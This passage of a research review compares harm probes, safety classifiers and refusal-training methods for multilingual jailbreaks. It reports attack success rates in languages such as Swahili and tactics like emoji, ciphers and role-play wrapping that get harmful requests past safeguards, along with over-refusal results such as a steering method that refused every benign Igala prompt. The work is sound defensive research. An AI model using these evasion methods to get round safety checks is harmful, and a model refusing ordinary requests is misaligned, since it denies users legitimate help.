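How much the probes missed depended heavily on their training data. Probes trained on BeaverTails caught 12 to 43% of AdvBench prompts, while those trained on a set of forbidden questions caught 0.4 to 15%. Larger models did not help. When trained on the forbidden questions, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 15% of AdvBench prompts, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version caught 0.4%. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, so a badly placed cut-off could explain some of these misses.

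A cut-off that was too high would not explain the false alarms. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions as harmless ones, turning a question about making a bomb, for example, into one about making bread. Across all the models and datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewrites. GPT-4o had to choose words that resembled the originals, so some rewrites may have been odd as well as harmless. But the probes also flagged 40 to 80% of the questions in XSTest, a separate set of ordinary, harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

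Wang and colleagues also tried different layers. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that probes trained on BeaverTails caught.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24% | 38% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33% | 46% | 43% |

The middle layer was best in two of the three models, but it still missed more than half the prompts. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference on the rewritten prompts. Probes on versions of the models without chat training did about as well as those on the chat versions, so safety training probably contributed little to what the probes detected.

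The models seem to contain more information about harm than these probes extract. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on two harmful and two harmless datasets, including AdvBench. They did not ask about the rewritten prompts or XSTest, however, so the models might make some of the same mistakes as the probes.

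### Whether a shared layer answers the objection

OMNIGUARD's text detector was trained on Aegis but still caught 87% of AdvBench and 89% of HarmBench prompts, averaged over all 73 languages and ciphers. Because these test prompts came from other datasets, the detector could not have succeeded merely by recognising translated copies of its training prompts. Wang and colleagues found that their probes caught less than half of each dataset's prompts, even in English.

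The training data is at least as likely an explanation as the layer. Wang and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so a probe could learn to tell the datasets apart. Verma and colleagues took both from Aegis. For images, however, they took harmful examples from two safety datasets and harmless ones from a general test of visual skills, which is the choice Wang and colleagues warn about.

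In principle, wording could still mislead a detector built on a layer with a high U-Score. A layer scores high when it preserves whatever survives translation, which includes phrasing and alarming words. If the question about killing a Python process has nearly the same activation in English and Swahili, a probe that wrongly flags one will probably flag the other. Choosing a shared layer can stop a detector from relying on particular English words, but not from relying on what those words commonly mean. Verma and colleagues did not test OMNIGUARD on XSTest or on prompts rewritten to be harmless.

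### Training a text detector on many surface forms

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that is separate from the model it protects. Its developers at Astroware AI trained it on harmful and harmless requests in as many forms as they could generate, instead of looking for a layer where those forms agree. The two versions are Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to read a prompt and write a safety label. They do not need access to the protected model's activations, so they also work with closed models.

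The developers started from a written set of rules with 2,940 subcategories and generated about 1.26 million training prompts. They wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. For example, they matched a request about arson with an analysis of a fire investigation. Because a classifier can't separate such a pair by alarming words, the pairing addresses the objection about wording more directly than a choice of layer can.

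They then varied the surface form of the prompts (surface augmentation) by putting them into encodings, look-alike letters, code blocks and data formats, or by wrapping them in role-play and claims of authority. They applied the same changes to harmful and harmless prompts so that neither an encoding nor a role-play would be evidence of harm. They kept all versions of a prompt, including translations and its harmless counterpart, in the same part of the data so that the classifier would not be tested on prompts it had seen in another form.

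For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. The final version uses both harmful and harmless prompts in 46 languages.

On seven English benchmarks, the smaller classifier had an average F1 score of 0.909 and the larger one 0.921, compared with 0.870 for PolyGuard, the best of the other detectors. On a separate benchmark in 17 languages, the smaller classifier scored 0.861, the larger one 0.880 and PolyGuard 0.871. A breakdown of the errors shows large differences between languages that are not visible in the averages.

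| Language group | False alarms, 0.8B | Missed harm, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Missed harm, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Languages in Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic languages | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

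The classifiers flag more than half of harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. A test with only harmful prompts would not have shown this, as Zhang and colleagues found with encoded text.

The developers attribute the false alarms to limited training data in these languages, including a low share of harmful examples, but their own figures do not support this well. Harmful prompts made up 29% of the Indic data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25 to 28% in the three other groups outside English. Each Indic language also had about as much data as each European one. Small models may process these languages less well, though the developers did not test that. The breakdown has no row for the seven African languages in the training data.

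*HaloGuard 1.0* reports no separate accuracy for encoded prompts and no comparison with a version trained without the surface changes, so it is unclear how much they helped. The developers intended the changes only to cover common disguises, not to teach the classifier to decode new ones. This kind of classifier therefore needs new training data when a new surface form appears, even if the main model can already read it.

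### Accuracy and cost in a matched comparison

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with text detectors under similar conditions. The researchers trained four probes on layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B (75% depth) and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter text detector on the same 20,000 examples. They also tested Qwen3Guard, a ready-made text detector. The task was to detect harmful responses that Qwen2.5-32B had written under two known jailbreaks, which is different from detecting harmful requests.

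The text detectors were slightly more accurate, with an AUC of 0.996 for Qwen3Guard and 0.982 for the best probe. The gap was larger once Guan and colleagues set a cut-off meant to flag 5% of safe responses. The best probe then caught 98.6% of harmful responses but flagged 19.0% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 96.8% and flagged 5.6%. They had only 51 safe responses for setting the cut-offs, so some of this error may be due to chance.

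A different probe did better while responses were still being written. It averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time and reacted to the highest average. It caught 91% of harmful responses, with false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 95%, usually earlier, but with false alarms on 5.8%.

The researchers estimate that Qwen3Guard needs about 750,000 times as much extra computation as this probe, because the probe reuses activations that the model has already computed. OMNIGUARD also reuses the model's activations, and Verma and colleagues measured it at about 120 times faster than the fastest text detector, not counting the main model's work.

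That advantage disappears if the detector has to run a second model. When Guan and colleagues fed responses from two smaller models through the 32-billion-parameter one, the probes needed a full extra pass and did worse. On responses from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best probe had an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.955 for the fine-tuned text detector.

Even so, such a probe can protect a model whose safety training has weakened. After further training on harmless data, the two jailbreaks succeeded on average 50% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter model. Blocking the responses the probe flagged cut this to 4.2%, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Blocking with text detectors also worked well in tests on a smaller model.

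For ordinary text, these results are good evidence for using probes as a low-compute first check and text detectors as a more accurate second one. They do not show which approach works better on new surface forms, because Guan and colleagues did not compare languages or encodings and read only one layer.

The two strategies can also be combined, since one concerns which layer a detector uses and the other concerns its training data. A classifier on OMNIGUARD's layer could train on pairs of harmful and harmless English prompts that share a topic and vocabulary. Testing it on new pairs in unseen languages, ciphers and code would measure how much of its accuracy comes from a signal of harm that survives the change of form. Repeating the experiment at other layers would show whether the shared layer is the right place to detect that signal.

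## Training refusal from the layer where meaning outweighs language

OMNIGUARD can flag a harmful request, but it doesn't change how likely the model is to answer. In *LASA* (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment), Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse when a harm classifier on a shared middle layer flags the request. This is the most direct test so far of whether safety training generalizes better from such a layer, because they trained in three languages, tested in ten, and also tried the classifier at other depths.

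### Choosing the layer

Yang and colleagues translated the same requests into several languages and recorded the activation for each version at every layer. They could then sort the activations in two ways, with each group holding either one request in all languages or all requests in one language. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For a single activation it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

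where a is the average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for an activation well inside its group, 0 for one on the border and negative for one that lies closer to another group.

Suppose two requests have these invented activations at one layer:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Request about fraud | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
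| Request about arson | (4, 0) | (4, 3) |

The English fraud request is 3 away from its Swahili translation, 4 from the English arson request and 5 from the Swahili arson request. If we group the requests by meaning, a = 3 and b = (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5, so s = 1.5 / 4.5 = 0.33. If we group them by language, a = 4 and b = (3 + 5) / 2 = 4, so s = 0. The four points form a rectangle, so the other three have the same scores, and the layer's averages are also 0.33 for meaning and 0 for language.

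The rule picks the layer with the largest value of

S(meaning) − S(language)

where each S is the average score over all activations. In the example the value is 0.33. At a layer where translations were 4 apart and different requests only 3 apart, it would be −0.33. Yang and colleagues call the winning layer the semantic bottleneck.

| Model | Layers | Semantic bottleneck | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
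| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | layer 14 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | layer 19 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | layer 29 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | layer 29 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | layer 21 | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | layer 25 | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | layer 42 | 66% |

They conclude that the bottleneck sits at a relative depth rather than a fixed layer number. The relation is loose, though. The bottleneck is at layer 29 in both of the larger Qwen2.5 models, even though one has 16 more layers than the other, so anyone using the method has to locate the bottleneck separately in each model.

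Other rules can pick different layers. OMNIGUARD's U-Score is higher for a layer that places translations closer together than unrelated sentences, but it doesn't measure how strongly sentences group by language. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about deleting facts from a model in every language at once, describes a score that measures only this grouping and is best at the layer where sharing a language adds least to the similarity of unrelated sentences. A layer that had also lost the sentences' meaning could score well. The silhouette rule accounts for both meaning and language.

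Martins and Dunn could identify the language at every layer of a small Llama model, so "bottleneck" is too strong if it suggests that the language is lost.

Distances between activations can also mislead. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, applied four measures of cross-language sharing to 21 models and found that the measures gave conflicting results. They attribute the conflict to activations that vary mostly along a few directions. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, two directions held 98% of the variation at the layer where sharing peaked, and much of the information about language had moved into the remaining directions. The study did not test silhouette scores, but those also depend on distances, so they may fail to capture the same information.

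### From a harm signal to a refusal

Yang and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained a small neural network to label requests as harmful or harmless from the activations at the bottleneck. If an activation has H entries, this classifier has about H² parameters, while one transformer layer has about 12H². The classifier therefore increases the parameter count of a model with L layers by a fraction of about 1 / (12L), or 0.26% for 32 layers.

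They then trained the model itself. On paper, the model learns the probability of an answer y given both the request x and the classifier's output z:

P(y | x, z)

In practice, z reaches the model as text. When the classifier flags a request, a fixed English sentence precedes the answer and states that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise the model answers normally. The training method was KTO, which learns from answers labelled desirable or undesirable.

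Passing the harm signal as text makes it available to earlier layers. Aziz and colleagues found that removing a harm direction weakened refusal most at layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B. LASA reads harm four layers later in each model, at layers 14 and 19. A signal read at layer 19 cannot reach layer 15 in the same pass, but a written warning goes through every layer when the model produces its next token.

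It also limits what LASA can show. The model learns to act on an English warning, which is different from strengthening its own refusal mechanism in the middle layers. The experiment therefore tests where to detect harm, but gives little evidence about where training should change refusal within the network.

### Results in ten languages

All the safety training was in English, Chinese and Korean. The tests used MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, in those three languages and seven others. Averaged over both sets, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate fell from 24.7% to 2.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 18.8% to 4.1%.

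For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained the same models with six existing methods. One, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), imitates example answers. The other five learn from judgements about which answers are good or bad. The best of the six averaged 4.4% on Llama (KTO) and 7.0% on Qwen (ORPO). The differences were much larger in Swahili:

| Attack success in Swahili (%) | Llama, MultiJail | Llama, HarmBench | Qwen, MultiJail | Qwen, HarmBench |
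|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46 | 58 | 56 | 86 |
| SFT | 38 | 45 | 51 | 67 |
| DPO | 19 | 29 | 47 | 70 |
| KTO | 19 | 25 | 57 | 73 |
| ORPO | 28 | 23 | 45 | 56 |
| CPO | 32 | 44 | 44 | 79 |
| MPO | 28 | 31 | 46 | 72 |
| LASA | 8 | 16 | 13 | 25 |

(The appendix gives higher rates for DPO on Llama, 29% and 32%, without explaining the difference.)

LASA's advantage comes largely from Swahili. Ordinary training had already brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero in most of the other languages. Without Swahili, ORPO does slightly better than LASA on HarmBench, with average rates of 2.2% against 2.6% on Llama and 2.1% against 3.4% on Qwen. In Javanese, Qwen gave harmful answers to 1% of HarmBench requests after ORPO and 6% after LASA. On MultiJail, LASA still does slightly better than ORPO without Swahili.

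The grading is also least reliable in Swahili. GPT-4o judged the responses, and in a check of 200 of them it agreed with human graders 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% in Swahili. Such errors could easily shift the rates by several points but are unlikely to produce a gap of more than 30 points on Qwen.

Training in more languages may work as well without targeting a particular layer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes safety training in 43 languages. Several of the trained models had average attack success rates of 0.5 to 2.7% on MultiJail outside English, and safety also improved in languages not used in training. A different model judged the responses, so these rates do not show which approach is better.

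### Moving the classifier to other layers

LASA's lead does not by itself show that depth matters, because LASA has a classifier and a written warning that its rivals lack. Perhaps any model would refuse more often with that help, whichever layer the classifier read. Yang and colleagues combined the classifier with three of the training methods, which allows a comparison with and without it:

| Average attack success (%) | Llama, without | Llama, with | Qwen, without | Qwen, with |
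|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| KTO | 4.4 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| ORPO | 4.7 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The classifier and warning helped every time. To test whether the choice of layer mattered, Yang and colleagues trained versions of Llama with the classifier at two layers before the bottleneck and two after it. Moving the classifier in either direction raised attack success. With the classifier on the last layer, the rate was 8.0%, almost three times the rate at the bottleneck and well above the 4.4% for KTO with no classifier.

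This is the paper's most important result because it shows that the layer the classifier reads from matters. The last-layer version had the same kind of classifier, warning and training, so those additions alone cannot explain LASA's success.

A classifier on the last layer does worse than no classifier, probably because the model comes to depend on the warning. In training, the warning accompanies most harmful requests, so the model has less need to recognise harm itself. If the classifier then misses a harmful request in Swahili, the model may treat the missing warning as a sign that the request is fine. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but could have by measuring how often the trained model refuses with the warning switched off.

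The last layer is also a weak baseline, since its activations are about to be turned into words in a particular language. Beating it does not show that the silhouette rule picks a better layer than testing each middle layer on validation data would. The comparison covers only Llama.

Chance is a smaller concern. The reported rates suggest that each test set has about 100 prompts per language, so 2.8% and 4.4% would be about 56 and 88 harmful answers out of 2,000. When Yang and colleagues repeated the training with data from three translation tools, LASA's rate on MultiJail stayed between 1.4% and 1.9%, compared with 3.4% for KTO.

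A single layer may still not suit every language. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) strengthened and weakened each layer of Llama-3.1-8B in turn and counted how many responses to harmful requests stayed safe in 18 languages. Layer 8 (25% depth) mattered in many of the languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out in Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 in Dutch. These layers affect refusal, but they need not be the best ones for detecting harm.

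Li and colleagues used their finding to filter out training data that weakens safety. Their filter, which reads several layers, beat a single-layer filter on three of four models. The two nearly tied on Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which LASA did best, so there is little practical reason to avoid a single layer on that model.

### Detection depends on comprehension

A classifier on the middle layers can only use meaning that the model has already extracted. Yang and colleagues compared their classifier's accuracy in Swahili with each Qwen2.5 model's Swahili score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The results followed a curve that rises steeply and then flattens:

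accuracy = c × (1 − a × e^(−b × MMLU))

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of a = 1, b = 6 and c = 0.95, a model would detect harm with 74% accuracy at an MMLU score of 25%, 90% at a score of 50%, and 94% at a score of 75%. Accuracy rises most at low MMLU scores, so a model needs only a moderate grasp of a language for the classifier to work, and fluency adds little.

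The curve fits the Swahili results almost perfectly (R² = 0.988, where 1 is a perfect fit), but a curve with three adjustable constants can closely fit a handful of models. Larger models also tend to be better at everything, so the fit doesn't show that better Swahili causes better detection. The causal link is still plausible, and it makes LASA an attractive answer to mismatched generalization, because a model's harm classifier should improve as the model learns to read a language, without new safety data.

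LASA will probably fail in languages where no layer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, because moving a classifier to a better layer cannot supply the missing information. Guarani is a likely example. *Minionese*, by Ifebi and colleagues, found that harmful and harmless Guarani prompts hardly separated at any layer of the three models it examined.

Other African languages may be harder than Swahili. Oppong and colleagues trained probes on English prompts and found that they often rated harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi as probably safe. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where the probes' harm ratings were much higher. But their measurements showed almost no shared harm signal for Swahili in Qwen2.5-7B, the model in which LASA cut the success rate of Swahili attacks from 56% to 13%. LASA's classifier evidently detected a signal that a comparison of average activations at layer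 16 had missed.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Yang and colleagues do not report how often their models refuse harmless requests in each language. A classifier that flagged most Swahili text would also have produced a low attack success rate. The trained models kept their general abilities, with multilingual MMLU scores rising from 48.5% to 50.0% on Llama and from 48.8% to 58.3% on Qwen, so indiscriminate refusal is unlikely. But exam questions seldom resemble harmful requests, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle borderline cases.

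In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) report that harm detection breaks down in low-resource languages when harmless prompts share alarming words with harmful ones. They trained harm probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset in one condition, and XSTest prompts containing those alarming words in the other.

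| AUC in Qwen2.5-7B | English | French | Hindi | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated harmless prompts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Look-alike harmless prompts | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.786 | 0.561 |

A developer who ran only the first test would think the probe worked almost perfectly in Amharic, but its performance on the second test is close to chance. Balani and Panda use this gap to challenge Aziz and colleagues, who concluded, using ordinary harmless prompts, that models represent harm well in low-resource languages.

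Balani and Panda also used a different layer in each condition, choosing whichever worked best in English. This was layer 13 of 28 (46% depth) for unrelated prompts and layer 23 (82%) for look-alikes. Late layers are more specific to each language, so some of the drop in Swahili could come from reading too late a layer. But in a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, the best layer for look-alikes was 20 of 32 (63%), within the range of LASA's bottlenecks, and the Swahili score still fell from 0.983 to 0.767.

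Poor translation is another possible cause, since a phrase like "kill a process" may lose its double meaning when translated. But it does not seem to be the main cause. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by less than 0.04 in the other two.

LASA's classifier could have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues took their safety and general data from different datasets, which may have let the classifier learn differences in topic and style. They also tested only clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests. Measuring the harm gap in Swahili with look-alike prompts would show whether the fall from 56% to 13% reflects better judgement or more refusal.

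### Emoji

Besides language, the only change of surface form that Yang and colleagues tested was emoji. They took the idea from *When Smiley Turns Hostile*, in which Cui, Feng and colleagues (2025) rewrote the 520 AdvBench requests so that emoji carried some of the meaning. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 gave extremely harmful answers to 28 to 66% of the rewritten requests, compared with 0 to 8% of the originals.

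The emoji were only part of the cause. When Cui and colleagues turned them back into words and kept the rest of the rewriting, the rate of harmful answers fell from 66% to 14% for GPT-4o, but only from 65% to 55% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new wording alone therefore produced most of Gemini's harmful answers.

When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised 87% of such prompts as harmful and Llama-3-8B recognised 41%. All the prompts in that test were harmful, so a model that labelled every prompt with emoji as harmful would have scored 100%. Cui and colleagues also found that plain and emoji versions of a request had clearly different activations at the last layer. LASA's account predicts such a gap near the output. They did not compare activations at the middle layers, which would have been more useful.

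Yang and colleagues divided their emoji prompts by how closely the emoji matched the original words:

| Attack success (%) | Original model | SFT | KTO | ORPO | MPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 29 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Loose match | 33 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 21 | 11 |

On both close and loose matches, LASA did better than KTO, the training method it builds on. But it only tied with ORPO on close matches and did clearly worse on loose ones, where the model has to work out the meaning in several steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The model may not have worked out the request's meaning by the middle layers.

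Some of the 11% may be misunderstandings rather than harmful responses. The paper prints one example of a failure, in which the model treats the emoji as a puzzle about risk assessment and explains the symbols one by one. The heading labels this response unsafe, while the accompanying text calls it safe but mistaken.

### Ciphers, code and attacks on the classifier

Neither the main paper nor its appendices include tests on ciphers or code. Evidence from other models suggests that both would be difficult. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) trained harm probes on plain text in versions of Llama-3-8B and applied them to transformed text. It used different prompts for training and testing and paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one in the same form, avoiding two mistakes that spoiled earlier cipher experiments. At layers 16 to 20 (50 to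 63% depth), the probes separated harmful from harmless plain text almost perfectly, but their AUC on transformed text was only about 0.80. In the early layers, they were near chance on transformed text.

Copying activations from the plain version of a harmful request into the run on the transformed version gave evidence that the weaker signal in the transformed run contributes to the failure to refuse. LASA reads layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, which Yang and colleagues chose using natural languages. That layer may be too early for a cipher if the model needs more layers to decode it.

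OMNIGUARD's text detector failed on requests inside programs. This is the closest evidence for code, because the detector also read a layer chosen for how similarly it represents translations of the same text.

Yang and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to defeat LASA. An attacker might look for a wording that keeps a request's meaning but that the small classifier misses. If the trained model relies on the warning, it could be less likely to refuse such a request than a model with ordinary refusal training.

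## Repairs placed elsewhere in the network

LASA ties refusal to a harm signal read at one middle layer. Other researchers have trained selected neurons throughout the network, exchanged whole layers between models, steered a model while it runs, or filtered its training data. Some repairs try to stop the model from producing a harmful answer instead of detecting the harmful request, and one teaches models to reason in writing before they reply. Nearly all the tests used translated requests or reworded English ones, so there is little evidence on ciphers and none on requests written as code.

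### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for the parts of a model that support refusal in each language. They define a neuron as one row or column of the attention weight matrices. They switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. In every layer, they listed the 3% of neurons that mattered most for 802 jailbreak prompts and the 3% that mattered most for 1,000 benign ones. More than 90% of the benign list was also on the jailbreak list. They removed this overlap from the jailbreak list and call the remaining neurons the language's safety neurons. Its shared safety neurons are those it has in common with English.

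On MultiJail, switching off each language's safety neurons raised Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate from 31% to 67%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 34%. Switching off just the safety neurons shared with English raised the rate in the other languages from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues call the two effects comparable and argue that refusal in other languages relies on these shared neurons, but the second rise was only 6 points, compared with 36 for the first. Even allowing for the smaller number of neurons switched off, each language seems to depend heavily on neurons of its own.

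The repair trains only the English safety neurons and freezes the rest of the model. The training data are the English jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, plus translations of both. This is meant to teach the model to use the neurons that already support refusal in English when it responds in other languages. The table gives average attack success on MultiJail in seven languages.

| Attack success (%) | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
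|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9 | 19.9 | 31.5 |
| English safety neurons trained | 1.6 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Same number of random neurons trained | 5.1 | 19.5 | 13.1 |
| All weights trained | 8.8 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| English safety neurons, English data only | 23.5 | 21.7 | 11.0 |

The comparison with random neurons is fair because it uses the same data and number of neurons, and it shows that the choice of neurons matters. In the last row, training the selected neurons in English alone made Gemma and Qwen less safe on average, so changing the right neurons was not enough to spread refusal to other languages.

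The repair also spread to languages left out of otherwise multilingual training. When the researchers excluded Bengali, the success rate of Bengali attacks on Llama still fell from 65.7% to 15.2%, compared with 6.0% when they included it. The rate also fell sharply in Thai, Afrikaans, Korean and Nepali when each was excluded. However, they did not repeat this test with random neurons or with all weights, so the multilingual data may explain the transfer just as well as the choice of neurons does.

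Training only the safety neurons left scores for maths and general knowledge within about a point of the original. Training all the weights cut Gemma's MMLU score from 79% to 13%. Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so this result suggests that the training run failed and is therefore a weak baseline. There are only a few examples testing refusals of benign requests, such as a request for a recipe for a dessert called a chocolate bomb.

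The selection may also have included many neurons that matter for ordinary requests. Attention makes up about a sixth of Llama's weights, so the top 3% of it is already about 0.5% of the model. Removing the overlap with benign prompts should have left far less, but Zhang and colleagues report training 0.51% of the weights.

### Middle layers from a safer model

Teaching a model a language can weaken its refusals. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary Korean instructions, and its rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose from 38% to 58%. They trained a second copy of the model on 2,000 English safety examples. Because both copies started from the same weights, layers from each can work together in one model.

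One existing method combines layers from a language-trained copy and a safety-trained copy of a model, using a fixed division. In Llama, it takes the first 8 and last 4 of the 32 layers from the language-trained copy and the middle 20 from the safety-trained copy. This follows the view that the first and last layers are specific to the form of the text, while the middle layers are shared across forms.

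Shin and Hwang instead choose layers by how much each kind of training changed them. If a layer accounts for 4% of the total change in the safety-trained copy and 3% in the language-trained copy, they use the safety-trained version in the merged model. If the two shares differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points, they average the two versions. In Llama, safety training changed the middle layers most, and Korean training changed the outer layers most. The pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili, and in Qwen3-8B.

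They tested the models on MultiJail prompts in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, with two AI judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen3Guard.

| Unsafe answers (%), by judge | Llama, Gemma 3 | Llama, Qwen3Guard | Qwen3, Gemma 3 | Qwen3, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0 | 32.6 | 41.4 | 22.2 |
| Language training | 53.9 | 37.8 | 51.9 | 32.3 |
| English safety training | 24.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 | 21.6 |
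| Both kinds of data mixed | 38.7 | 26.0 | 42.7 | 25.8 |
| Fixed layer swap | 31.5 | 21.2 | 40.0 | 21.5 |
| Layers chosen by change | 31.4 | 18.7 | 38.1 | 21.5 |

Merging layers worked better than training one model on both kinds of data, and choosing the layers automatically worked at least as well as the fixed division. But in Llama, English safety training alone gave the lowest rates. The merged model's averages on three ability tests were only 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than the safety-trained copy's, which is too small a gain in the languages to make up for its higher rates. The original model beat both on two of the three tests.

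The results are weakest for Swahili. Merging did not help Qwen3 in that language, and the gap between the two judges' unsafe rates was far larger than the change from any repair. For the original Qwen3, one judge called 73% of the Swahili answers unsafe and the other 27%. On a sample of 50 Swahili prompts, the judges agreed with human labels only 64% and 70% of the time, and the humans had read the answers in Korean translation. Shin and Hwang did not measure refusals of benign requests.

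### Steering with and without a harm detector

Faruna's method for African languages, LSR-Anchoring, changes no weights. It sets a floor, α, for how strongly each activation points along the English refusal direction:

h(new) = h + max(0, α − r̂ · h) r̂

Suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the floor is 4. A harmful prompt in an unfamiliar language has activation (2, 1) and scores 2.0, so the clamp moves it to (3.2, 2.6), which scores 4. A harmless prompt at (0, 0) moves to (2.4, 3.2), which also scores 4. The clamp raises every prompt below the floor, harmful or not, to the same score, which erases the difference between those prompts along r̂.

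Faruna used 100 harmful and 50 benign prompts per language, except in Igala, which had 90 harmful prompts. Faruna clamped at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B (38% depth), but at layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (93%).

| Model | Language | Rise in refusals of harmful prompts (points) | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yoruba | 100 | not measured |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Igala | 100 | not measured |
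| Mistral-7B | Igala | 75 | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | Yoruba | 25 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Igala | 49 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yoruba | 35 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hausa | 51 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | Igala | 81 | 100% |

The clamp made Llama-3-8B refuse every benign prompt in Igala. Faruna's summary puts benign refusals below 8% for Mistral and Qwen, but Qwen's results in Yoruba and Hausa are far higher. Some Llama-3-8B figures also cannot be right. The refusal rate in Igbo supposedly rose 80 points from a baseline of 30%, which would make it 110%.

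Many of the flagged refusals were not about harm. One annotator checked 128 outputs and found that the smaller models' refusals mostly expressed uncertainty about the language. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 92% of the flagged refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. The large model's results are therefore the most promising, but without refusal rates on benign prompts, they cannot show whether it became better at recognizing harm or refused everything. Scores on English MMLU fell by less than a point in the smaller models.

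Faruna also replaced the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. Refusals rose by 70 points in Igbo and 6 in Yoruba. However, Faruna inferred the effect on benign prompts from changes in output probabilities rather than by counting refusals.

Aziz and colleagues avoid the clamp's main problem by first classifying each prompt as harmful or harmless. Their small classifier reads one middle layer (31 to 54% depth, depending on the model), in the range where steering also worked well in Sarvam-30B. The method adds a harm direction taken from ten high-resource languages if the classifier flags the prompt, and removes that direction otherwise. They trained the classifier on those ten languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table gives the average harm gap in six low-resource languages.

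| Harm gap (percentage points) | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 |
| High-resource examples only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 |
| With 64 target-language examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 |

Averaged over the three models, this method raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The resulting gap between the two refusal rates was 54.5 points, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 for two earlier steering methods, the second of which refused over half of the harmless prompts. All three methods used the same models, examples, test prompts and judge, so this is one of the fairest comparisons of repairs. However, the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, and Balani and Panda's results suggest that look-alike prompts would be much harder for the classifier.

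In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered. In Qwen, it had caught 68% of such prompts, but adding the direction did not make the model refuse them. Better harm detection would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

### Filtering training data with several layers

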